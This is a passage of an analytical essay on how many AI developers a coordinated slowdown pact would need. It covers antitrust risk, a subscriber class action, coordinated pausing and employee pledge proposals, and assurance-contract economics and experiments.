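Safety might not count for much under the rule of reason either. Felstead cites a case in which an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction.

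The antitrust risk rises with the degree of commitment. Felstead compares versions of a scheme in which developers pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because a Section 1 case requires an agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, this is more defensible than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products. If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, they risk per se treatment. Verification and penalties for defecting make a pause more effective but also help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

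US antitrust officials had not resolved this when Felstead wrote in June. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI labs. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended, but he is an adviser and does not enforce it. Even sympathetic federal enforcers would give the companies limited protection, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases and private plaintiffs can seek triple damages.

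Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Both positions make sense if Altman was thinking of evaluators and Amodei of limits on pace. A waiver covering only conversations would let companies discuss a quorum, but they might need further protection before they could sign an agreement.

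### The class action

On 18 September, without waiting for an agreement on limits, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (named in the suit as SpaceXAI) in federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making subscriptions less valuable.

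The plaintiffs trace the start of the coordination to the July letter, according to KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, but they place most of it on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied. One could restate their argument in terms of contract law, with the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. They object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

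The latest reported ruling is procedural and does not settle whether there was an agreement or whether it was illegal. In October, Koenig (2026) reported that the plaintiffs opposed xAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let xAI separate.

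Recent rulings in other industries suggest how the argument might go, although applying them to AI is an inference. These rulings only let cases proceed, which is a much lower bar than winning. In August 2026 a Massachusetts judge let students sue 32 colleges over early admissions and treated a joint statement as direct evidence of an agreement, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed*. In September an Illinois judge allowed a case against cardboard manufacturers, partly because public announcements shortly preceded closely timed price rises, according to A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026).

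The AI companies have a reasonable answer to both. Their leaders wrote separate posts that mostly agreed with a general aim. Their conduct also differed, since Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held its own back. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing* reports that in 2025 a judge in northern California dismissed a suit against hotel operators because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged parallel conduct, even though they had alleged an invitation to collude. The AI plaintiffs would have less need to show parallel conduct if the court accepted the posts as direct evidence of an agreement.

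The companies also face legal pressure in the other direction. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI. If the nonprofits won an order against all five, it would cover the same companies as a pact that takes effect only once all five have joined, and no company would need to persuade another to join.

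### Choosing a quorum under legal risk

No court has ruled on a pact of this kind, so the implications for the quorum are inferences. Raising a share threshold from 67 to 80 percent reduces leakage by putting more of the industry under a single agreement among competitors. The cardboard plaintiffs cited the defendants' market share of 85 percent or more as a reason to suspect a conspiracy. Plaintiffs suing over an AI pact could take a similar figure from the activation condition, at least if it measured revenue. A share of compute is a less direct guide to a share of sales.

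Antitrust risk is a weak argument for a small quorum. Under the per se rule, an agreement between two competitors can be illegal, just as one among five can, and the two-company pact that Sacks described would be between the firms he calls a duopoly. Quorum size matters more under the rule of reason. A larger pact restrains more of the market, but a smaller one might restrain competition without making anyone safer, because companies outside it would not slow down.

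The form of a promise probably matters more to antitrust risk than the number of developers it requires. An unconditional promise needs no answer from anyone, but when a developer says publicly that it will slow down if three named rivals do, it invites them to reply, and their replies may be evidence of an agreement. Naming the rivals makes this worse because each rival knows exactly what its acceptance would complete. That precision makes the offer worth relying on, but a plaintiff would also want to show it to a jury. A pact that needs four signatures and has three may be risky as well, because three competitors have already signed a contract even though it restrains nobody yet.

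Thresholds based on share of compute or revenue also require someone to know each company's figures. If rivals exchange those figures directly, they give plaintiffs more evidence of coordination. An independent auditor could collect them and announce only whether the parties had reached the threshold. That would limit the information exchanged, but the underlying agreement to slow down would remain.

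Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a legal mandate are plainly not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. According to Fortune, Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Until that changes, American developers that want a quorum have to choose between stating it clearly enough for rivals to rely on and keeping it vague to limit their legal risk.

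## Two proposed schemes: coordinated pausing and an employee pledge

Two proposals give more detail than the companies have on how a joint slowdown would start. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out what would make developers stop and what would let them resume, but does not specify a quorum. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, is a plan for researchers themselves to stop work, and is much clearer about who else must sign before the pledge takes effect.

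### Pausing when a model fails a test

Coordinated pausing has five steps. Developers or auditors test models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers receive a warning and pause related work. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place. The paused work resumes only once it meets set safety thresholds. In June 2026, Felstead still called this the most developed pause proposal.

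Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, one failed test triggers a pause. Their summary gives no minimum number of developers for any of the scheme's four versions, but how each version works suggests who would have to join.

In the voluntary version, developers pause under public pressure. There is no agreement to sign, so no developer has to join first. A developer whose model fails pauses alone and learns afterwards whether its rivals will follow. A rival that carries on faces only criticism.

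In the second version, developers collectively agree to pause under certain conditions. An agreement needs only two developers, so the parties would have to write their own activation condition. A developer that stays out has no duties and can use the pause to catch up. This version also carries the greatest antitrust risk.

In the third version of coordinated pausing, one auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. If each developer signs its own contract with the auditor, the first to sign could be bound before its rivals decide whether to sign. The auditor could prevent this by holding the signed contracts until enough developers had signed. It could also keep the signers' names secret until then, so that no holdout would know how badly the others needed it.

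The fourth version is a law requiring developers to run the tests and pause. The law applies whether or not companies agree to it, so none can hold out, but developers in other countries can continue unless their own governments pass similar laws.

The warning to other developers poses a problem when some have not joined the scheme. Outsiders would learn from it that the capability is achievable and that their rivals have stopped work on it, but without it they may run into the same danger unprepared. Members could tell everyone about the danger and share the technical details only among themselves, though even a warning without those details would reveal some information.

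With a larger quorum, each member also has to stop more often. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a model that fails, the chance of at least one failure among *n* members is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19 percent for two members and 52 percent for seven. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because rivals tend to reach similar capabilities at similar times and their failures would cluster. Still, a developer that trusts its own models more than its rivals' has a reason to want fewer partners, even though that means more leakage.

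Companies later adopted something like the second step. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that the four companies promised to halt development of models that were too dangerous, but the promise was voluntary and its text allowed their approaches to "evolve in the future". A developer doesn't need a quorum to stop work on its own dangerous model, only to stop because a rival's model is dangerous. The clauses about rivals in the developers' safety policies, however, mostly loosen restrictions.

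### "Every other lab"

In March 2026 the protest group Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other lab did the same, in effect a quorum of all the labs. The group's event page says that at Davos that January, Hassabis told an audience he was open to a conditional pause, and Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. If the page is accurate, Amodei thought a quorum of two was manageable and that the other competitors were the obstacle.

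The demand has several wordings. Sloan, in *Stop AI march*, quotes one that requires every other major lab in the world to pause "credibly". He joined the march because he admired the demand's simplicity and thought the companies could conceivably meet it. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* announced a July march demanding that companies stop if every other major AI company "(and China)" did. "China" could mean each Chinese lab or the Chinese government. If it means the government, the quorum would consist of several companies and a state. "Major" is also about as vague as "near the frontier".

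Read literally, the demand leads to the same deadlock as Anthropic's June offer. To avoid this, a commenter on *You should come to The AI Protest* suggested that each lab promise to stop once every major lab has committed to the same policy. The labs could publish their promises months apart, without negotiating or signing anything together, and all would take effect when the last lab published its own.

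The labs would have to adopt exactly the same policy, though. If Anthropic's promise required inspections and OpenAI's did not, Anthropic could say that OpenAI had committed to something else. A common text would solve that problem, but it would not help if a lab refused to publish a policy, because the rule still requires unanimity.

### A quorum inside each lab

The LessWrong proposal would bypass the companies by seeking commitments from their staff. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposed labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The author leaves *N* and *K* open and wants employees surveyed first to find out whether they would sign any version.

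This is a nested quorum, with a headcount quorum inside each lab and unanimity across the seven labs. The pledge activates only if every lab has at least *N* signers. Suppose *N* is 100, six labs have 150 signers each and the seventh has 40. The stoppage would start at all seven labs only once 60 more people signed at the seventh, however many more signed at the other six.

Unanimity makes sense from a researcher's point of view, since someone at Anthropic who thinks Meta is less careful would not want to walk out while Meta's staff kept working. But unanimity also gives employers back the power the pledge was meant to take from them, because any one company could prevent a stoppage at all seven by frightening its own staff out of signing.

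The chance of success also falls quickly. If each lab has an 80 percent chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, there is a 21 percent chance that all seven succeed and an 85 percent chance that at least five do. The labs would probably influence one another, which would make unanimity more likely than 21 percent. But if one lab has only a 5 percent chance, a pledge that requires all seven has at most a 5 percent chance, regardless of the others.

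One alternative is to activate the pledge at 700 signatures from any mix of labs, the total if each of the seven labs had 100 signers. Another is to require 100 signers in any five of the seven labs. Both rules would activate in the example above. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, show how differently the two rules could work. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other employers. The table treats those signatures as if they had been pledges.

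| Activation rule | Six labs with 150, one with 40 | July letter | Labs the rule can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in each of seven labs | No | No | None |
| 700 in total | Yes | Yes | Up to six |
| 100 in each of five labs | Yes | No | Any two |

Anthropic and OpenAI alone had 863 signers, so under the total rule their staff could have walked out while the other five labs kept working with almost all of their staff. Those five would tend to be the labs whose staff worry least about the race. The July letter falls two labs short of the five-of-seven rule, because only three labs had at least 100 signers.

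If the two Chinese labs cannot take part, all five of the others have to reach *N*, and xAI can block the stoppage just as it could under unanimity. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists xAI among the signers' employers. But xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had fewer than 18 signers between them in the 28 July copy, because the 18 also include people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. At least one of the three therefore had fewer than six, so even a quorum of six per lab would have failed.

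The July letter is an imperfect guide to who would join a pledge to walk out. It asked the US government for help, so staff in China had little reason to sign. Signing also did not oblige anyone to stop work, so a walkout pledge would probably attract fewer people everywhere. The ranking of labs by number of signers can also change with the subject. In February, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against Pentagon demands to use their models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Almost 400 of its first 450 or so signers worked at Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. On the July letter, OpenAI had far more signers than Google.

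A fixed *N* also treats labs of different sizes alike. A hundred people might be most of one lab's capability researchers but only 5% of another's, so the same quorum could halt one lab and barely slow the other. Setting the quorum as a percentage of each lab's researchers would be fairer, but only the labs know how many they have. A commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs are generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout may not matter for much longer.

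### How long the stoppage lasts

The same commenter argued that labs just behind the leaders have to be included, citing the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 160, while Meta's Muse Spark had 155 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 154. The commenter put the leaders' progress at about 13.6 points a year and estimated from these figures that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. The author agreed that the second tier was close and pointed out that Meta and xAI were already on the list.

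*K* therefore affects who must be in the quorum. A lab that is *g* points behind and keeps improving at *r* points a year catches up after 12*g*/*r* months if the leaders stop completely. With the commenter's scores, Meta would take 4.4 months and xAI 5.3. The leaders could keep their lead through a three-month stoppage without either lab in the quorum, but not through a six-month one. If the walkout only halved the leaders' pace, Meta would need 8.8 months. These estimates are rough, since a lab that follows others may improve faster or slower than they do.

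This problem is harder for coordinated pausing because the pause has no fixed length. Developers resume when they have met the safety thresholds, which might take weeks or years. An outsider that the members can safely ignore for three months may overtake them in the sixth month, so a quorum that is large enough on the first day may later be too small. The members could agree on a maximum length, or recruit more developers before extending the pause.

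### Publishing the count

Under the employee pledge, a website would publish a running tally of signers at each lab without naming the labs, with entries such as "Org. A: 27". The author hopes the tallies would show the public how many researchers are willing to make a sacrifice, and let signers know when the stoppage was getting close. They might also attract more signers, as visible progress sometimes attracts backers in crowdfunding.

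Hiding the labs' names protects staff at a lab with few signers but makes the quorum harder to reach, because everyone can see that one lab is behind but the people who could do something about it don't know that it is theirs. The February letter took a more open approach. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) quotes its organisers' argument that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

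The number of signatures can also overstate how many researchers would stop work. While one lab has three signers and needs 100, researchers at other labs can sign without expecting to have to stop, so the count includes some who only want to send a message. They can't be told apart from those who would stop work until the last lab nears its quorum, and by then some of them may want to withdraw their signatures.

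The author thinks that signers probably need a way to withdraw if their circumstances change, and that they should withdraw if they leave their lab. If signers could withdraw freely, the pledge could stay just short of activation forever, because people could leave whenever the last lab reached 95. The organisers could make withdrawals take effect only after 30 days' notice. They could also require every lab to stay above *N* for a few weeks before the stoppage began, which would filter out accidental activations but give nervous signers longer to back out.

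### What signing could cost

Signers would have to give their real names and prove where they work. The author admits that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The website would keep the names secret unless the pledge activated, and would then publish them just as the signers stopped doing their jobs. Many employees want anonymity even when signing an ordinary letter. About half of the early signers in February withheld their names, as did 267 of the 1,134 on the July list.

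*What if AI safety employees unionised*, also from 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to resign together if their company crosses certain red lines. A third party would tell the employer only how many had signed. Cryptography could replace most of the third party's role, as it does in Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only once more than *k* people have named the same person. The pledge doesn't depend on other companies, so rivals can't block it, but it doesn't require them to slow down either.

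Researchers on work visas would risk more than their colleagues. Holders of an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If an employer dismissed them at the start of a three-month stoppage, their time would run out before the stoppage ended. Non-profits are exempt from the annual H-1B cap and could hire some of them, but the work would have to be genuine, and hiring dozens of highly paid researchers at once could ruin a small organisation. Many researchers would also have to give up unvested shares. A lab with many staff facing these risks could therefore fall short of *N* even if most of its researchers wanted to stop.

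In China, signers could attract government scrutiny and face consequences well beyond losing their jobs, and collective action of this kind has few precedents there. Requiring *N* signatures from Alibaba and DeepSeek makes everyone else's pledge depend on the people who can least safely sign. The author asks whether a version without those two companies would be worthwhile. That depends partly on how long the stoppage lasts and how far behind the Chinese labs are. The commenter compared the labs when DeepSeek's newest model did not yet have a score on the index.

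## Assurance contracts and crowdfunding

The employee pledge and crowdfunding campaigns on sites such as Kickstarter are both assurance contracts. In a crowdfunding campaign, organisers collect backers' money only if the pledges reach a target. Since at least the 1970s, economists have proposed using such contracts to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. A slowdown that makes AI safer is a public good because a developer that refuses to slow down also benefits from the lower risk.

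### What a refund fixes

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike. A dike six feet high will hold back the river, and a lower one is useless. A resident who helps to finish the dike gains 900. One who lets the neighbours build it gains 950, and one who works on a dike that is never finished loses 100. If nobody builds, nobody gains or loses anything.

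Building a shared dike is a prisoner's dilemma with two separate problems. First, each resident has a reason to stay at home whatever the neighbours do, because the work is wasted if the others don't build and unnecessary if they do. Second, even residents who would never knowingly free-ride may stay at home if they can't tell whether their neighbours feel the same way.

An assurance contract prevents wasted effort. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike, so a resident who turns up when the neighbours don't loses nothing. But if enough neighbours turn up, a resident still gets 950 by staying at home, compared with 900 by helping.

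The mayor can make the dike conditional on everyone in town taking part, a rule called named-party unanimity. This removes the temptation to stay at home while others build, because a resident who does so stops the dike and gets nothing. Turning up is the best choice if everyone else does, but it makes no difference if anyone else stays at home, because the dike won't be built.

Unanimity therefore allows many equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. For 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million, and the town builds the dike in only one of them. Five developers facing a unanimity rule have 27 equilibria. In one they all join, and in the other 26 at least two stay out. If signing has even a small cost, such as a lawyer's fee, only two equilibria remain: everybody signs or nobody does. Developers that expect each other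 to refuse will then refuse, which confirms their expectations.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, argue that most of the pessimistic equilibria are implausible. In their model, people offer whatever they like towards a streetlight. If the offers cover the cost, the collector buys the light, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Both offering nothing is an equilibrium, because neither wants to buy the light alone. But neither has reason to offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never be enough. An offer of 0.5 costs the neighbour nothing if it fails and gains them 0.1 if it succeeds. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that if people avoid offers that can never be enough and allow for small mistakes by others, they will buy the light whenever it is worth more to the group than it costs.

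The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman think a little uncertainty would do no harm, but with more uncertainty, people may offer too little, accepting a lower chance of success to pay less.

The proof also requires the good to be all or nothing. Suppose each of the two neighbours values a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and one light costs 1 while two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth buying, but one neighbour has to pay at least half the cost, 1.15. The plan to buy two lights fails because that neighbour could pay 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them.

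An AI slowdown also comes in degrees. If members of a pact slowed by 10 percent for each developer that joined, a developer that stayed out would reduce the slowdown only slightly and still benefit from the rest. If instead nobody slowed until the quorum was met and everybody then slowed by the full amount, a developer needed for the quorum could prevent the slowdown by refusing, so it couldn't count on the others' restraint. This is an argument for a single quorum over a sliding scale. Bagnoli and Lipman also show that people can buy several lights efficiently if they collect the money in rounds and stop when a round falls short, although this result requires stronger assumptions about how people reason. Developers could do something similar by agreeing to a one-month pause and requiring a new quorum for each further month.

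### Paying people when the pledge fails

Tabarrok addresses pessimism with the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the pledges fall short. He gives an example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). A project costs $800, and ten people each value it at $100. If all ten pledge, each pays $80 and the project goes ahead. If fewer than ten pledge, nobody pays and each person who pledged receives $5.

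Someone who expects at least one other person to refuse does better by pledging, because they collect the $5 bonus and pay nothing. Someone who expects all nine others to pledge also does better by pledging, because they get $100 of benefit for $80, while refusing would stop the project. Pledging is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. If everyone pledges, the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this with a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which never costs anything because it prevents bank runs. The bonus can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing.

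The argument fails once the threshold is below the number of people invited. Suppose the project costs only $640, so eight payments of $80 are enough, but the organiser still invites ten people. The table shows what one person gains under each rule.

| Others who pledge | Ten needed: pledge | Ten needed: stay out | Eight needed: pledge | Eight needed: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | $5 | $0 | $5 | $0 |
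| Seven | $5 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| Eight | $5 | $0 | $20 | $100 |
| Nine | $20 | $0 | $20 | $100 |

When the organiser needs only eight pledges and eight others have made them, staying out is worth five times as much as pledging. The bonus still helps, because anyone who expects the project to fail wants to pledge. Tabarrok shows that in any equilibrium without randomised strategies, exactly eight people pledge and the project goes ahead. But there are 45 possible pairs who could stay out, and the model doesn't determine which pair will. If three or more people stay out, the project fails.

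How much the bonus helps depends on how many others people expect to pledge. Let *p* be the probability that exactly seven others pledge and *r* the probability that eight or more do. Pledging is worthwhile if 20*p* + 5(1 − *p* − *r*) > 80*r*. If *r* is 10 percent, *p* must be above 23 percent with the bonus, compared with 40 percent without it. The bonus makes people more willing to pledge, but someone who is fairly confident that enough others will pledge still does better by not pledging.

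A bonus also can't make people want a project that costs them more than it is worth. Suppose all ten must join and each has to pay $120 for a benefit of $100. Nine people pledge in order to collect the $5 bonus, but the tenth refuses because completing the contract would mean a net loss of $20, so the contract fails.

Tabarrok also considers the case where each person knows only how much they themselves value the project. If values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and the project costs the organiser nothing, a profit-seeking organiser does best by requiring pledges from about half of those invited, though the project still fails half the time. If values cluster tightly in the middle, the best threshold is higher, and in one example with 100 people it is all 100. In general, the best threshold is slightly above the number of people the organiser expects to accept, because a pledge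 is most likely to be decisive there. An organiser who wanted a slowdown instead of a profit might choose differently, but the model gives some reason to think that unanimity suits groups whose members care about the outcome to a similar degree.

### Results with real players

In the usual experiment, each player gets some tokens and privately decides how many to contribute to a shared good. If total contributions reach a set threshold, every player receives a fixed reward; otherwise the players get their tokens back. *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) reports that groups typically succeed only 40 to 60 percent of the time, even after practice. Bagnoli and Lipman's theory predicts that they always succeed, so it leaves out something important about how people behave.

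In *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (1999) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with one of their own to compare games with low, medium and high step returns. The step return is the good's value to one player divided by an equal share of its cost, which is 100/80, or 1.25, in Tabarrok's example. Players contributed more when the step return was higher. This suggests that reducing what each developer loses by slowing down could help as much as adjusting the quorum.

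Whether each player is essential also seems to matter. In *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010), 120 people played in groups of five for 25 rounds. Groups did relatively well when everyone had to give most of their tokens, and also when players had so many tokens that one or a few of them could pay for the good. They did worst in between, when the good required substantial contributions but no single player was essential. A pact that needs most developers but can spare any one of them resembles this middle case. With only four or five groups in each version of the game, the result is only suggestive.

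The 2016 experiment tested a rule closer to unanimity. Each player proposed a contribution for every member of the group, and the group got the good only if all the proposals were identical and reached the threshold. This is harder than contributing enough, yet groups succeeded more often once they had some experience. Proposing contributions for everyone made no difference by itself, so the improvement came from having to agree. Alberti and Cartwright explain that the rule makes every player essential, protects players from giving more than they agreed to, and directs attention to an equal split of the cost. In earlier experiments without the agreement rule, recommending an equal split never raised the success rate above 60 percent.

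This is the best experimental support here for requiring everyone to join, but it may not carry over to AI developers. An earlier version of the work, *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2011), reports that groups took a few repetitions to coordinate, whereas developers may get only one or two serious attempts at a pact. The players also could not go ahead without full agreement, much as residents of an apartment building can't alter it without unanimous consent. Alberti and Cartwright point out that climate policy is different, because Europe can cut its emissions whatever the United States does. AI developers can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. A developer that blocks a unanimous pact may therefore hope that its more cautious rivals will slow down anyway, or form a smaller pact without it. Unanimity discourages free-riding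 only if those rivals would go back to racing if the pact failed.

Laboratory tests of refund bonuses have been encouraging. In an experiment Cason and Zubrickas published in 2017, the bonuses increased the provision of public goods, according to Cato Unbound. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) tested a version in which the bonus is proportional to the pledge. That could suit developers of different sizes, since a large company that offers to give up more would also receive more if the pact failed. Tabarrok, who later joined them, summed up the laboratory results as "they work!" in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). He invented the mechanism, so he is not a neutral judge, but Cason and Zubrickas published their 2017 test without him.

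Crowdfunding shows that assurance contracts can work outside the laboratory, and Cato Unbound notes that they have raised billions of dollars. This is weaker evidence that they can fund public goods, because many backers are buying a product in advance, and people who don't back the project don't get the product at that price. Tabarrok shows that if only pledgers can use the good, pledging is a dominant strategy at any threshold, because there is nothing to gain by staying out.

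A pact could imitate this by giving its members something outsiders can't have, such as government contracts or access to shared safety research. But in the example with eight of ten needed, someone who expects eight others to pledge gets $100 by staying out and $20 by joining, so the members-only benefit would have to be worth more than the full $80 cost of joining.

### Letting each party set its own quorum

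All these schemes require someone to choose a single threshold for the whole group. A conditional contribution mechanism avoids this by letting each participant state the minimum group size at which it will commit. The organiser then binds the largest group in which every member's condition is met.

Suppose that, of the five developers in the earlier example, A and B each want at least three members including themselves, C and D want four, and E wants five. If everyone joins, all five conditions hold and the pact binds all of them. If E refuses to take part, the conditions of the other four still hold and they go ahead. But if D also wants five, the pact collapses when E refuses. D drops out because only four are left, which leaves too few for C, and without C there are too few for A and B.

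Letting each developer set its own quorum would be useful when developers disagree about how many rivals are enough. Anthropic, for example, could ask for more partners than OpenAI does. But if E, the fifth developer, knows that the other four will go ahead, it still does best by refusing. The five can prevent this by all asking for five members, which would restore unanimity and give each of them a veto. The mechanism therefore saves developers from negotiating one number, but it doesn't remove the tradeoff between free-riding and vetoes.

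### From donors to AI developers

Frontier developers are few and know who their rivals are, so unanimity is more realistic than it would be among thousands of donors, and each developer can more easily see that its own refusal would be decisive. Their small number also makes refund bonuses easier to organise. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. A sponsor of an AI pact would have a short list of candidates, although it might still struggle to tell which of them wanted a slowdown.

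Incomplete information may matter less than the theory suggests. *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* (Marks and Croson, 1999) found no significant difference in how often groups provided the good when players lacked full information.

The result that signing is a dominant strategy under unanimity still holds among a few developers if each of them prefers a joint slowdown to the race. If one doesn't, the pact can fall one signature short while all the others collect the bonus for having signed. Some of them may have signed only because they expected the pact to fail. The bonus would also have to outweigh the downsides of signing, which for American companies include the risk of an antitrust suit. Tabarrok's model also leaves out bargaining over terms, so it is of little use for predicting how a veto holder would behave.

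A crowdfunding pledge is a single payment, whereas a slowdown requires continuing restraint. Until the pact activates, a developer gives up very little by signing, and the refund guarantee works as it does for money. The guarantee no longer helps after activation, because if the pact collapses in its third month, members cannot recover the time they spent not training models. An activation condition therefore keeps a developer from starting a slowdown alone, but the other members can still quit later and leave it slowing down by itself.

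In a scheme Bagnoli and Lipman describe, people take turns making small payments, and everyone stops for good if anyone skips a turn. This can work if the payments never end, because whoever skips a turn always loses the others' future payments. It fails if the number of rounds is limited and the good can grow by tiny amounts, because in the final round there are no future payments to lose. For AI developers, this means a pause with a fixed end date is weakest in its last weeks. It also suggests applying the quorum throughout the pause, so that members know the others will resume development if too many leave.

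The theory changes most when outsiders gain at the members' expense. In Tabarrok's town, a resident who doesn't help build the dike leaves more work for the others, but they are still much better off than they would be without a dike. Members of an AI pact, however, may be worse off with a rival outside it than if everyone had raced.

In the ten-person example, suppose each outsider costs each member $15 once the pact is active. Members then gain $20 if nobody stays out, gain $5 with one outsider and lose $10 with two. A quorum of eight now fails even with the bonus, because seven people sign and collect their $5, but an eighth would activate the pact and lose $10. A quorum of nine succeeds, because the ninth signer gains $5 by completing it. For ordinary public goods, lowering the quorum makes success easier, but when outsiders are rivals, a quorum can be so low that nobody wants to complete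 it. Economists study this problem in models of coalitions that face outside rivals.

AI safety also differs from the goods Tabarrok analyzes because nobody knows how much restraint it requires. He limits his analysis to goods whose proper size people can estimate, such as a bridge or a dike. Developers can agree on an activation threshold and check whether they have reached it, but that threshold may not be enough to produce the safety they want. If the quorum is too low, like a dike too low to stop a flood, developers again face the fear of wasted effort that the assurance contract was supposed to remove.

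The step return gives a rough measure of how confident developers would need to be that the quorum is high enough. Suppose a developer values a successful slowdown at *V*, gives up *S* to take part, and puts the chance that the quorum is high enough at π. Joining is worthwhile only if π*V* > *S*, or π > *S*/*V*. When members share the burden equally, *S*/*V* is 1 divided by the step return. If *V* is 100 and *S* is 80, the developer has to be more than 80 percent sure, but if *S* were half as large, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. Developers may therefore join a short slowdown that requires little sacrifice even if they doubt the quorum is high enough, but they would need to be confident in the quorum to join a long and demanding one.

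## How large the quorum should be: models and experiments

Economists who study climate treaties have a standard way to work out how many parties a pact needs, and it also suits companies. Suppose there are six identical firms. Slowing down costs a firm 10, and each firm that slows makes AI safer by an amount worth 3 to each of the six, including itself.

If slowing costs a firm 10 and gives every firm a benefit of 3, no firm will slow alone. If *s* firms slow together, each of them gains 3*s* − 10 and each outsider gains 3*s*. Three members would each lose 1, while four would each gain 2. In general, the smallest number of firms that gain by slowing together is the cost divided by the benefit per firm, rounded up. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) shows this for a similar game.

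With a quorum of four, the two outsiders gain 12 each and the four members gain 2 each. Every firm wants the pact to start but would rather be one of the two outside it. If firms announce their decisions one at a time, each has a reason to refuse early, because the first two to refuse gain 12 each and the other four must then choose between 2 and nothing.

This trick stops working under a quorum of six because every firm is pivotal and has to choose between 8 and nothing. Unanimity also produces the largest total gain, 48, compared with 40 for five members and 32 for four. A firm that doesn't yet know whether it will be inside or outside can expect 8 under unanimity, 6.7 with a quorum of five and 5.3 with a quorum of four, so it should vote for unanimity.

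That is one answer to Carraro and colleagues' question of why countries with a reason to free-ride would bind themselves. In their model, the parties themselves choose the quorum before deciding whether to join. They show that the result can be a pact that covers only some of the countries and is held together by its quorum.

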